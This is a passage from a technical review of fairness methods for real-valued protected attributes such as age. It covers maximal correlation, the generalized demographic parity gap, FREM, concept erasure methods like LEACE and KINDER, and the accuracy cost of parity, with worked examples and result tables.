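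Their alternative, GeDI, regresses the prediction on functions of S that the user chooses, such as S, S² and S³, and adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. With S alone it equals

|Cov(S, Ŷ)| / Var(S),

the slope of a straight line through the predictions. The result is in the units of the prediction and is the same on every run. GeDI measures how the average prediction changes with age, so it cannot detect changes in spread, and it finds only the shapes that the chosen functions can express.

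### Polynomials in place of networks

Giuliani and Lombardi's 2025 paper keeps maximal correlation but restricts f and g to polynomials. The user sets the degree (5 by default), which makes the restriction explicit. Raising the degree never lowers the estimate, so a user can raise the degree until the estimate levels off, which happened at about degree 3 on three standard datasets. An optimisation routine finds the best coefficients without random starting weights, and these coefficients show what kind of relationship the method has found.

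A faster version transforms one variable at a time and returns the larger of the two correlations. It needs only ordinary least squares and runs almost 100 times as fast, but it returns zero for the lending example with scores of 20, 50 and 80. The full version, using polynomials of degree 2, finds the correlation of 1.

On simulated data with known relationships, most estimators performed similarly. The density estimate was often too low. The two-network estimate was too high when the points lay around a noisy circle, and the functions it had learned gave much weaker correlations on new points from the same circle. This drop is direct evidence of overfitting and undermines the earlier argument that the highest estimate is the best. The polynomial estimates were close to the true values except for y = sin(x²), which oscillates too quickly for polynomials of degree 5 to fit.

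Giuliani and Lombardi then trained networks with the loss

L_P + λ·max(0, HGR(Ŷ, S) − τ),

which penalises only correlation above a chosen limit τ. The weight λ adjusts itself during training, so nobody has to tune it. The table gives results on held-out data from five-fold cross-validation. The score is R², the share of variance explained, for the first two datasets, and AUC for Adult.

| Dataset, attribute and limit | Score without penalty | Score with polynomials, with networks | Correlation with polynomials, with networks | Training time in seconds |
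|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income, 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.36, 0.35 | 70, 88 |
| Communities, share of white residents, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.27, 0.28 | 0.37, 0.46 | 39, 60 |
| Adult, age, 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.19, 0.20 | 57, 73 |

The polynomials were faster and gave more repeatable results than the two networks, but they did not make the models more accurate. On the Communities data, the smallest of the three datasets, both methods met the limit in training and exceeded it on new data. The networks exceeded it by more, but each method measured correlation with its own estimator, so the two figures, 0.37 and 0.46, are not strictly comparable. Whichever estimator it used, a lender that has to stay below a limit would need to check the correlation on data kept out of training.

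### Insurance prices and fair data

Insurance researchers have adopted maximal correlation because premiums and ages are both continuous. *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) uses the density estimate to measure how premiums, or parts of them, depend on a protected attribute. Giuliani and Lombardi found that this estimate is often too low, so an insurer that relied on it alone might think its prices are fairer than they are. *OptiGrad* (2024) applies maximal correlation to the final commercial premium, the price the insurer offers customers after adjusting the expected cost of claims.

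*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) adjusts the data with the prediction task in mind, and uses maximal correlation to critique the broader approach of making the inputs independent of S. That approach guarantees fair predictions, because a prediction is a function of the inputs and its maximal correlation with S cannot exceed theirs. But it may also remove associations that the model would never have used, which reduces accuracy without making the predictions any fairer. In the paper's tests with three types of regression model, adjusting the data for the task gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness.

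## Removing a real-valued attribute without a trained adversary, 2022 to 2026

The usual shortcut for a real-valued attribute is binning, or dividing its range into bands and treating each band as a group. A lender might split its applicants at age 40 and then apply any method designed for two groups. Since 2022, researchers have developed measures of dependence that do not require bands. Developers can add these measures directly to the training loss instead of training an adversary.

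### What age bands hide

Suppose a lender's applicants are spread evenly between ages 20 and 60. The average predicted probability of repayment rises in a straight line from 0.3 at age 20 to 0.7 at age 40, then falls in a straight line to 0.3 at age 60. The overall average is 0.5. Splitting the applicants at 40 produces two bands that both average 0.5, so the model seems to ignore age. Splitting them at 30 produces averages of 0.40 and 0.53. The table gives the average distance between a band's mean and the overall mean, weighted by band size.

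| Cut-points | Average distance |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.05 |
| 35 and 45 | 0.075 |
| 30, 40 and 50 | 0.10 |
| no bands, exact ages | 0.10 |

With unlimited data, bands can only understate the distance, because differences within a band cancel out. Finer bands reduce this error, but in small samples they tend to overstate the distance. Each band's average then depends on few people, so chance moves it away from the overall average, and a chance difference in either direction adds to the measured dependence. In simulations with 100 people, Kong and colleagues used bands to estimate a related distance whose true value they knew. For one encoder, the average overestimate rose from 0.012 with two bands to 0.037 with three and 0.056 with four.

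Bands also discard information about how close two people's values are. With a cut at 40, applicants aged 39 and 41 fall into different groups, while applicants aged 41 and 59 fall into the same group.

Both problems affect training. Kong and colleagues split age into two bands in the Adult census data and applied three methods designed for binary attributes, including LAFTR. Beyond a certain point, none of the three further reduced how much predictions depended on exact age. They also tried one of the methods with more bands, but it stopped improving at ten bands on the Adult data and at three on the smaller crime dataset.

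### Borrowing from people of similar ages

Without bands, the sample may contain only one prediction from which to estimate the average at an exact age. Kernel smoothing uses people of similar ages as well, and gives closer ones more weight:

m(s) = Σⱼ K((sⱼ − s)/γ)·ŷⱼ / Σⱼ K((sⱼ − s)/γ).

The kernel K is a function that peaks at zero, and the bandwidth γ sets how wide the peak is. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of five years, a person one year from the target age gets 98% of the weight of a person at that age. The weight falls to 61% at five years, 14% at ten, and less than 0.1% at twenty.

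The bandwidth replaces the cut-points as the main choice. If it is too narrow, each estimate depends on a handful of people and is noisy, and if it is too wide, the estimates blur real differences. An extremely wide bandwidth gives every age the overall average, which makes any model look fair. Two measurements are therefore comparable only if they use the same bandwidth.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, compared the accuracy of bands and kernels. If the average prediction changes smoothly with the attribute and each method uses its best width, the squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/3) for bands and N^(−4/5) for kernels, where N is the number of people. Ten times as much data divides it by about 4.6 with bands and 6.3 with kernels. In simulations, the chosen width also affected the error much more with bands than with kernels.

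### The generalized demographic parity gap

Jiang and colleagues used these estimates to measure the generalized demographic parity gap,

GDP = E over S of |E[Ŷ | S] − E[Ŷ]|.

The GDP is the average distance between the mean prediction at each attribute value and the overall mean prediction. In the lending example, the overall mean is 0.5 and this distance is spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, so the GDP is 0.1.

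For a binary attribute, GDP is the ordinary gap between the two groups' mean predictions multiplied by

2·P(S = 0)·P(S = 1).

The factor is one half when the groups are the same size and smaller when they are not, so GDP can be low even when a model treats a minority very differently. If 2% of applicants are over 70 and their mean prediction is 0.3 below everyone else's, GDP is only about 0.012.

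GDP compares averages, so it is zero when the mean prediction is the same at every age. Kong and colleagues write that a GDP of exactly zero implies independence, which is true of yes-or-no decisions but not of scores. In the earlier example with scores of 20, 50 and 80, the average score was 50 at every age, so GDP was zero, yet a cut-off of 60 accepted only 45-year-olds. GDP is 4/9, or about 0.44, for the model that approves every 45-year-old and nobody aged 25 or 65, so it detects a dependence on age that a least-squares adversary misses.

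### A penalty compared with an adversary

Jiang and colleagues trained networks to minimise L_P + λ·GDP, estimating GDP by kernel smoothing. They compared this penalty with an adversary that received the prediction, and with Mary and colleagues' penalty based on maximal correlation. On the Adult data, with age as S and GDP below 0.02, the GDP penalty gave accuracy more than one percentage point higher than the alternatives. On two social-network datasets, it cut GDP by at least 80% while reducing accuracy by about 2%. On the tabular data, it took less than half the adversary's running time. The evaluation favours Jiang and colleagues' method because it judged the models by kernel-estimated GDP, which their method minimises.

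The adversary was unstable, and a larger λ sometimes left more dependence on the protected attribute. The maximal-correlation penalty had the same problem without an adversary, so removing the adversary is not enough by itself to make training stable.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that an adversary reduces GDP implicitly. They rescale S and Ŷ to lie between 0 and 1, score the adversary by 1 minus its average absolute error, and prove that the best adversary's score is never below GDP. But an adversary that always guesses one half scores at least one half, and GDP never exceeds one half. The inequality therefore holds for every predictor and gives no reason to expect GDP to fall when the adversary fails. For example, when the model approves only 45-year-olds, the adversary scores two thirds with or without seeing the decision, yet GDP is 0.44.

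Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, object to GDP for a different reason. Like demographic parity, GDP rules out a perfect predictor whenever average outcomes differ by age. They aim for equalized odds instead, by giving some training examples more weight than others. An older method, Reweighing, calculates these weights from the number of people in each group. Xi and Yu replace the counts with density estimates, so neither the attribute nor the target has to be divided into groups. The weights are fixed before training, so any learning algorithm can use them. Xi and Yu prove that the weights achieve equalized odds in the training data if a further independence assumption holds.

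### A distance between whole distributions

GDP applies to one set of predictions, but an organisation that shares a representation needs assurance about predictors that others will build later. Equal averages do not provide that assurance. Suppose the representation Z is a single number that averages zero at every age but varies more among older people. A later predictor that uses Z² will give older people higher scores on average.

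Kong and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of Z at each age with its overall distribution. They start from a family V of functions that each turn a representation into a number. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference that any function v in V can produce between their averages. Averaging this distance over ages gives

D = E over S of [max over v in V of |E[v(Z) | S] − E[v(Z)]|].

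This measure is called the expectation of integral probability metrics (EIPM). Each function v acts as an adversary for distinguishing people of one age from everyone else. Calculating the measure directly would require a separate adversary for every person in a batch, or 1,024 adversaries at the batch size used for the Adult data.

Their method, FREM, avoids this by choosing a family for which the best function has a formula. The distance is then the maximum mean discrepancy, which Prost and colleagues had applied to predictions for two groups. It needs only a measure of similarity between representations,

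k(z, z′) = exp(−|z − z′|² / 2r²),

where r sets how close two representations must be to count as similar. For each pair of people i and j in a batch of n, define

aᵢⱼ = K((sᵢ − sⱼ)/γ) / Σₗ K((sᵢ − sₗ)/γ) − 1/(n − 1),

where the sum runs over everyone except person i. This number is positive if j is closer in age to i than most people are, and negative if j is further away. The estimate of D is

(1/n)·Σᵢ √(Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢⱼ·aᵢₖ·k(zⱼ, zₖ)), with j and k different from i.

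For example, a person of 45 might be compared with four others, two also about 45 and two so much older that their kernel weights are practically zero. The values of aᵢⱼ are then +¼, +¼, −¼ and −¼. If the younger pair share one representation, the older pair share another, and the similarity between the two representations is q, the expression under the square root is ½ − ½q. This person contributes √½, or about 0.71, if the representations are completely dissimilar (q = 0), and zero if they are identical (q = 1). The contribution is also zero if each pair contains one person with each representation.

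The encoder and prediction head both train to reduce L_P plus λ times this estimate. Since all the weights are updated to lower the same loss, there are no longer opposing updates to balance. The method requires extra arithmetic because the formula has about a billion terms for a batch of 1,024. For equality of opportunity, the same calculation uses only people with Y = 1.

Kong and colleagues considered other distances. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions, fails with these weighted samples because its estimate depends only on the weights, not on the representations.

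### What a low distance guarantees

If D is exactly zero and V is rich enough, every bounded prediction head has a GDP of zero. In practice D is small but positive, and the guarantee becomes

GDP of f(Z) ≤ D + 2ε,

where ε is the largest difference between the head f and the closest function in V. The proof replaces f with that function. This changes the mean prediction at each age by at most ε and the overall mean by at most ε, which accounts for the 2ε.

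The bound is useful for smooth heads but not for a hard cut-off. A yes-or-no decision jumps from 0 to 1, and any smooth function must differ from it by at least one half somewhere. The bound is then at least 1, which is uninformative because the GDP of a decision cannot exceed one half. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to smooth prediction models. A lender that approves everyone above a threshold would therefore have to measure the GDP of its decisions separately.

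The second theoretical result concerns the error in estimating D. Leaving out logarithms and a term for the complexity of V, the error is at most proportional to

γ² + 1/√(nγ).

The first term comes from using data from people of other ages, and the second from having too few neighbours. The two are equal when γ is proportional to n^(−1/5), which gives an error of order n^(−2/5). This is consistent with the rate that Jiang and colleagues found for GDP, which is for squared error. According to Kong and colleagues, the rate does not depend on how many numbers Z contains, because the smoothing applies only to S. The complexity term can still grow with that number.

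The proof assumes that no attribute value is very rare, but few applicants are 90 years old. Its constants are unknown, so the result does not give the kind of numerical limit that FARE's certificates do. The result also applies to an estimate of D from the whole sample, but training estimates D from one batch at a time, with only 200 communities per batch on the crime data.

### Choosing the bandwidth

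The simulations with 100 people show how much the bandwidth matters. The attribute correlated at 0.4 with one input and not at all with the other. The table gives the typical error of each estimate of D, in hundredths, for three encoders that relied on the correlated input to different degrees.

| Estimate | 20% of Z from the correlated input | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bands | 3.42 | 3.98 | 3.66 |
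| Four bands | 6.15 | 4.91 | 4.51 |
| Kernel, γ = 0.3 | 5.81 | 4.55 | 4.07 |
| Kernel, γ = 0.5 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Kernel, γ = 0.7 | 1.80 | 3.19 | 3.75 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the kernel estimate is clearly better than binning. In all three cases, it was better at its best bandwidth but did worse than two bands at a bandwidth of 0.3. The best bandwidth also depends on the representation. In another simulation with 300 people, the best of the three bandwidths was 0.3 when Z was a single number and 0.7 when Z had ten numbers. With ten numbers, the error was 0.006 at a bandwidth of 0.7, 0.019 with two bands, and 0.045 at a bandwidth of 0.3.

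On real data the true distance is unknown, so Kong and colleagues chose the bandwidth using a fifth of the training data. Other settings mattered less. Gaussian, triangular and parabolic kernels gave similar results, as did values of r between 0.8 and 1.5.

### FREM on real data

Kong and colleagues tested FREM on the Adult, crime and social-network datasets. In the crime data, S was the share of Black residents in a community and the target was the violent crime rate. The table gives averages over five random splits. Both measures of dependence apply to the predictions.

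| Method | Mean absolute error | Maximal correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.096 | 0.569 | 0.346 |
| Adversary that guesses S from Z | 0.149 | 0.384 | 0.226 |
| LAFTR, S split at its mean | 0.154 | 0.375 | 0.169 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, S split at its mean | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.053 |
| GDP penalty on Ŷ | 0.164 | 0.128 | 0.078 |
| Maximal-correlation penalty on Ŷ | 0.153 | 0.115 | 0.050 |
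| FREM | 0.149 | 0.104 | 0.022 |

FREM left the least dependence, and far less than the adversary at the same prediction error. Replacing the adversary with a formula seems to have helped more than treating S as continuous, because the maximum mean discrepancy with just two bands reduced the correlation to 0.128, while LAFTR, which trains an adversary on the same two bands, left 0.375. Kong and colleagues adapted the adversary from Zhang and colleagues' method themselves, so better tuning or a density adversary might have narrowed the difference. The test sets contained only 200 communities.

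FREM also did better than the two penalties applied to predictions, which is surprising because those penalties impose a weaker requirement and should reduce accuracy less. The GDP penalty reached a lower training loss than FREM, and Kong and colleagues attribute its worse test results to overfitting. If they are right, the stricter requirement on Z helped the network to generalise. On the social-network data, FREM and the penalties performed about equally well.

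### Whether FREM was the first of its kind

Several earlier methods learned fair representations for continuous attributes without binning, though Kong and colleagues knew of none. The censored autoencoders of 2018 allowed continuous attributes, and BR-Net and its successor trained encoders of brain scans to hide age in years. In 2020, Grari and colleagues applied their maximal-correlation adversary to the representation and tested it with continuous attributes.

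FREM adds an estimate that needs no trained adversary, a convergence rate for that estimate, and a bound on the GDP of later predictors. Grari and colleagues' 2020 method would be the most informative comparison because it also aims for full independence. The table instead includes Mary and colleagues' older maximal-correlation penalty, which applies only to predictions.

FREM currently handles a single continuous attribute. Kong and colleagues think requiring the same distribution for every combination of several attributes might be too strict.

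### Erasing an attribute with a formula

Another group of methods, called concept erasure, leaves the encoder unchanged and transforms the representations it produces. Researchers developed many of these methods for language models. INLP, an early method, trains a linear model to predict S, removes the directions that model used, and repeats. RLACE trains a linear adversary instead. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces this training with a formula, and He and colleagues have applied it to chest X-rays.

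For a single real-valued attribute the formula amounts to two regressions. First fit an ordinary linear regression that predicts S from Z, and call its guess ℓ(Z). Then regress each number in Z on that guess and keep only what the guess does not explain:

Z′ = Z − Cov(Z, S)·(ℓ(Z) − E[S]) / Var(ℓ(Z)).

Every coordinate of Z′ has zero covariance with S, so the best linear regression of S on Z′ always predicts the mean of S. The transformation also changes the representation as little as possible.

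With a binary attribute, zero covariance means that both groups have the same average representation, which is enough to defeat every linear classifier. With a real-valued attribute, zero covariance guarantees only zero correlation. In the earlier example where Z singles out the 45-year-olds among people aged 25, 45 and 65, the covariance is already zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Erasing S and S² would remove this pattern, but the user would have to choose which functions of age to erase, much as they would choose age bands.

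Later methods cover some non-linear patterns. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, describe several of them:

- QLEACE also removes information that quadratic functions of the representation could reveal.
- KCE trains an adversary that uses a chosen kernel, and protects only against adversaries with that kernel.
- SAL removes the directions that covary most with the attribute, and has a kernel version.
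- Obliviator (2026) minimises statistical dependence in order to stop non-linear attackers in general.

Removing an attribute with a formula is much faster than removing it through repeated training. Mogharabin and colleagues timed several methods on data from 72,114 hospital stays, used to predict which patients would die in hospital. LEACE took 1.4 seconds and SAL took 7, while KCE took 150, INLP 172 and RLACE 217.

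### KINDER

KINDER combines a kernel with projection. It works only with discrete groups, so age has to be split into bands, which again requires choosing cut-points. On the crime data, KINDER used racial groups, whereas FREM used the share of Black residents as a number.

The method has three steps.

1. Convert each representation into M new features of the form √(2/M)·cos(ω·Z + b), with random ω and b. These random Fourier features approximate a Gaussian kernel, so straight lines in the new space correspond to curves in the old one.
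2. Keep a running average of the new features for each group, and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the group averages differ.
3. Project those directions out, and pass only what remains to the prediction head.

With G groups, the basic version removes at most G − 1 directions. Higher orders also remove directions in which the groups' covariances or higher moments differ. The projection is fixed after training, and applying it to a new person does not require their protected attribute. It can remove the directions from a finished representation or form part of a network during training.

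Mogharabin and colleagues criticise earlier methods for defining success as the failure of a particular kind of attacker, and present KINDER as independent of the choice of attacker. However, KINDER guarantees only that, with exact group averages, the cleaned groups agree on the statistics the user chose. Full independence follows only if those statistics determine the whole distribution, or if the groups differ only by linear transformations and shifts of a shared hidden variable. The basic version equalises only the averages, so a non-linear attacker could still find other differences between the groups.

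Their own measurements show substantial dependence after erasure. The table covers tweets, with S as the author's dialect. HSIC is a kernel measure of dependence that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when the variables are independent. Values in every column except the first are relative to the features before projection.

| Version | Size of the change to the features | HSIC | Gap in averages | Gap in covariances |
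|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.16 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Second order | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Third order | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

The third-order version changed the features by more than half their original size and still left 43% of the measured dependence. The first row is puzzling because the first-order version should make the averages equal but barely changed the gap between them. In theory, running averages that lag behind the true ones would leave a gap, though probably not one this large. But in a related comparison on the same data, KINDER left less dependence (0.46) than the linear methods INLP (0.56) and RLACE (1.01).

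The results for later predictions are mixed. Mogharabin and colleagues predicted people's occupations from short biographies, with gender as S, and averaged the results of three runs. KINDER raised accuracy from 80.1% to 82.1%, while LEACE lowered it to 79.4%. The average gender gap in correctly identified occupations fell from 19.6 points to 14.3 with KINDER and to 13.0 with LEACE.

The hospital data show why repeated runs matter. In the main comparison, building KINDER into the network reduced a combined measure of the gap between racial groups from 23.2 to 15.4. In a revised evaluation with three runs, the gap was 20.6 without KINDER and 22.1 with it, and varied by 8.3 between runs. In a separate task, predicting the length of intensive care stays, KINDER reduced the error for the worst-served age band from 2.88 to 2.78 days but increased it for the worst-served combination of race, gender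 and age from 8.0 to 8.8 days.

KINDER has no adversary to tune, but Mogharabin and colleagues still searched over eight kernel widths, four values of M and five orders. They selected the settings that gave the best predictions on validation data, without considering fairness. An organisation that needs to hide an attribute would also have to set a limit on leakage and choose among the settings that meet it.

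## What removal costs in accuracy, and how the cost is measured

A debiased model usually makes more mistakes than an ordinary one, because the protected attribute and inputs correlated with it often help predict the target. Researchers mostly report this loss as a drop in overall accuracy, but the same drop can look small or large depending on what it is compared with. The 2018 census experiment is a good example because Zhang and colleagues published the full counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

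### One census result, counted three ways

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 5,421 | 10,860 | 16,281 |
| Correct, ordinary model | 5,036 | 8,969 | 14,005 |
| Correct, debiased model | 4,845 | 8,911 | 13,756 |
| Correct if the answer is always "low income" | 4,831 | 7,604 | 12,435 |

The debiased model made 249 fewer correct predictions, which is the published drop from 86.0% to 84.5%, or 1.5 percentage points.

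Most people in the data have low incomes, however, so always answering "low income" is right 76.4% of the time. The ordinary model made 1,570 more correct predictions than this constant guess, and the debiased model made 1,321 more. By this measure, debiasing eliminated about 16% of the model's gain over the constant guess.

The loss also fell mostly on women, who are a third of the test set but account for 191 of the 249 lost correct predictions. Among women, the ordinary model made 205 more correct predictions than the constant guess, and the debiased model made only 14 more. Among men, the lead over the constant guess fell only from 1,365 to 1,307. Nearly all of the loss among women came from low earners whom the debiased model labelled as high earners, the kind of error that would lead a lender to approve people who then default.

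These counts come from one pair of models, and the goal of debiasing was equalized odds. They do not measure the accuracy lost in achieving demographic parity, because the debiased model still labelled 21.9% of men and 11.8% of women as high earners.

### Trade-off curves

A trade-off curve shows how accuracy and fairness change together as λ varies, while a single debiased model shows the accuracy lost at only one value of λ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, varied λ on a slightly smaller version of the census data. They aimed for demographic parity and gave the adversary a network's last hidden layer as input.

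| λ | Overall error | Demographic parity gap, in points | Women's error plus men's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 15.7% | 18.9 | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 | 27.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 | 28.6% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 | 29.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 | 36.0% |

Going from no adversary to λ = 5 removed 15.7 points of the gap and added 0.9 points of error, while going from 5 to 50 removed only another 0.4 points of the gap and added another 3.5 points of error. The last row alone would therefore suggest that the method adds about five times as much error as it needs to. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so its smallest differences may be due to chance.

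A model belongs to the Pareto front if no other model is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and better on one. Tracing the front takes a lot of computation. For its comparison, *You Only Debias Once* (2025) trained 20 models from scratch, with weights from 0.05 to 1. The paper's method trains a single model and lets the user choose the balance between accuracy and fairness afterwards.

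*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compares whole trade-off curves using two areas, called hypervolumes. The standard hypervolume is larger when a method's good settings cover more of the favourable combinations of accuracy and fairness. The inverted hypervolume is larger when the method has poor settings. A method that scores high on both works well for some values of λ and badly for others. This matters for adversarial debiasing because a larger λ sometimes makes both accuracy and fairness worse.

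Curves drawn from trained models show what those models achieved, and a better method might achieve more. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, define the best possible curve as the lowest value, over all encoders and prediction heads, of

(1 − λ)·L_P + λ·Dep(Z, S),

where Dep is a measure of dependence that is zero only under independence. They approximate this curve with a formula instead of a trained adversary, and both Y and S can be continuous. To make the formula possible, they replace L_P with a measure of how strongly Z depends on Y, and they simplify Dep to the squared covariances between the numbers in Z and functions of S. This simplified measure is zero whenever each number in Z has the same average at every value of S. It guarantees full independence only under a further assumption, that the representation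 is approximately normal.

### Comparing models at the same level of fairness

When one model is more accurate and another is fairer, their results do not show which method is better. A useful check is to make the ordinary model fairer in the crudest possible way and measure how accurate it still is.

Replacing the census model's predictions with "low income" for a random share of people would shrink the gaps in both error rates in proportion. Bringing both gaps down to the level reached with the adversary would require replacing about 92% of the predictions, and accuracy would fall to about 77.1%. The model trained with the adversary was 84.5% accurate, so the adversary did more than make the predictions less informative.

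*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) includes such a baseline. The networks recognised either the objects (COCO dataset) or the activity (imSitu dataset) in photographs of people, and S was the person's gender. The networks were scored by F1, which combines the share of true labels a network finds with the share of its labels that are correct. Leakage was measured by training a new attacker to guess gender from the network's outputs, on data where chance accuracy is 50%.

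Some leakage is unavoidable, since an attacker can guess gender correctly 67.7% of the time even from the true COCO labels. A network that makes mistakes should leak less than this simply because of them. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until the labels' F1 score matched the network's, then compared leakage from the two.

| Network | F1 | Leakage from the network | Leakage from equally inaccurate labels | Excess, in points |
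|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ordinary | 53.75 | 70.46% | 60.53% | 9.93 |
| COCO, with adversary | 52.54 | 64.92% | 60.35% | 4.57 |
| imSitu, ordinary | 40.11 | 76.93% | 56.46% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, with adversary | 37.85 | 62.65% | 56.02% | 6.63 |

The adversary removed 54% of the excess on COCO for 1.21 points of F1, and 68% on imSitu for 2.26 points.

Wang and colleagues built a noise baseline by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the ordinary network's last layer before classification. The noise reduced both gender leakage and task performance, which gave a curve of F1 against excess leakage. A debiasing method is worth using only if it does better than this curve. They also tried blurring people, blacking them out and balancing the training data, but only adversarial training consistently did better than the noise baseline. Blacking out the box around each person in COCO, for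 example, left 5.29 points of excess leakage and reduced F1 to 41.81.

Part of the excess may come from a difference in format. The attacker received detailed scores from the networks but only yes-or-no values from the labels, and scores can carry more information. This difference applies to every network, so it is less of a problem when comparing the networks with each other.

Repeated runs are as important as matching when comparing the accuracy of two methods. On the Adult data, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports an accuracy of 81.6% ± 1.3 points for adversarial debiasing and 82.4% ± 0.4 points for a penalty on the demographic parity gap. The 0.8-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs of adversarial debiasing, so comparing a single run of each method could easily have reversed their ranking.

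### The loss that unequal outcomes force

When outcomes differ between groups, demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable. Let b₀ and b₁ be the shares of the two groups with Y = 1, and suppose a classifier gives the positive label to a share r of each group. It must be wrong about at least |b₀ − r| of the first group and |b₁ − r| of the second, because only wrong labels can make the share of positive labels differ from the share of positive outcomes. Adding the two gives Zhao and Gordon's lower bound,

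error₀ + error₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

In the 2018 census test set, 30.0% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes, so under demographic parity the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.1%. The ordinary model's error rates were 17.4% for men and 7.1% for women, which add up to 24.5%. Because this total is already above the minimum, the bound alone does not rule out achieving parity without losing accuracy.

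This limit would constrain a much more accurate model. If a model were wrong about 2% of each group, the two groups' error rates would sum to 4%, and reaching parity would raise that sum to at least 19.1%. The conflict between accuracy and parity becomes harder to avoid as predictions improve.

The bound weights both groups equally regardless of size, so it can overstate the effect on overall accuracy. A perfect predictor could reach parity by mislabelling 19.1% of women and no men, which would make it wrong about 6.4% of people overall. If a model satisfies parity only approximately, the bound falls by the size of the remaining gap. For Zhao and Gordon's model with λ = 5, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 16.5%, and they actually summed to 29.5%.

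They prove the bound for two groups, but averaging over S extends the argument to real-valued attributes. If b(s) is the share of people with Y = 1 at S = s, the overall error of a classifier that satisfies demographic parity is at least

min over r of E|b(S) − r|.

In the earlier lending example, average predictions rose from 0.3 at age 20 to 0.7 at age 40 and fell back to 0.3 at age 60. If true repayment rates follow the same pattern, any approval rule that is independent of age must be wrong about at least 10% of applicants.

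### The exact cost for numerical predictions

For numerical predictions scored by squared error, the cost of parity has an exact formula. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, assume that the model receives S and that S takes finitely many values. Let f*(x, s) be the best prediction without any fairness requirement. Demographic parity then adds at least

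min over ν of Σ pₛ·W²(νₛ, ν)

to the squared error. Here pₛ is the share of people in group s, νₛ is the distribution of f* in that group, and ν is the one distribution that all groups will share. W is the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square change that turns one distribution into the other. The best ν, called the barycenter, is a kind of average of the groups' distributions.

The proof also yields a recipe for the best fair prediction:

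1. Compute f* for a person and find its rank within that person's group.
2. Look up the value of f* at the same rank in every group.
3. Average these values, weighted by the size of each group.

Suppose the first group makes up a quarter of job candidates. The candidate at the 70th percentile of each group has a predicted market salary of 40,000 euros in the first group and 50,000 in the second. Both receive ¼·40,000 + ¾·50,000 = 47,500 euros. If the groups differ by 10,000 euros at every rank, the average salary stays the same, and the typical (root-mean-square) change is about 4,330 euros.

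The adjustment requires only people's inputs and group membership, not their outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues prove that if it uses data on n people from the smaller of two groups, the largest expected difference between the groups' cumulative distributions is at most 6/√(n + 1), however bad the original model is. With 10,000 people in the smaller group, the bound is about 6 percentage points.

For two groups with normally distributed predictions, the extra error is

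p₁·p₂·[(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²].

Full parity therefore reduces accuracy even when groups differ only in spread. If two equally large groups have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3, full parity adds ¼·2² = 1 to the mean squared error, while mean independence adds nothing. Petrulionyte and colleagues ask only for equal averages to avoid this loss. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) suggests another compromise, requiring parity only in the tails of the distribution. This could suit an employer who interviews only the highest-scoring candidates.

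Partial parity can reduce accuracy much less than full parity does. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), the error added by full parity equals the unfairness of the unconstrained predictor, and partly fair predictors lie on the path between that predictor and the fully fair one. Moving every prediction halfway to its fair value leaves the groups half as far from their shared distribution but adds only a quarter as much error as full parity, because the error is squared. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) also lets users choose how far predictions may depart from parity.

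### A real-valued attribute worked by hand

The theorem of Chzhen and colleagues does not cover attributes such as age in years, but a Gaussian example does. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let

X = Y = S + N.

S could be age on a standardised scale, and N everything else that affects the outcome. Without a fairness requirement, the prediction Ŷ = X is perfect.

If the model can use S, it can predict X − S = N, which is independent of S and gives a mean squared error of E[S²] = 1. No fair predictor can do better, because if Ŷ is independent of S, the error Y − Ŷ has a covariance of 1 with S. Since E[S²] = 1, the mean squared error must then be at least 1.

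A model that is not allowed to use S must predict from X alone. Any function of X that varies also depends on S, so the only fair prediction is a constant, which makes the fair model useless. The best constant is 0, and its error is the variance of Y, which is 2. Withholding S therefore doubles the error that parity adds.

A weaker definition of fairness would not help in this second case. The best guess of S from X is X/2, so any function of X that is uncorrelated with S is also uncorrelated with Y and predicts Y with an error of at least 2. Even a linear least-squares adversary would remove everything useful for predicting Y.

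The whole trade-off curve has a formula as well. If the maximal correlation between Ŷ and S may be at most ρ, the least possible error is

1 − 2ρ√(1 − ρ²) if the model may use S, and

2 − 4ρ² if it may not.

Both formulas hold for ρ between 0 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, the correlation of the perfect predictor.

| Maximal correlation allowed | Least error with S as an input | Least error without S |
|---|---|---|
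| 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 1.84 |
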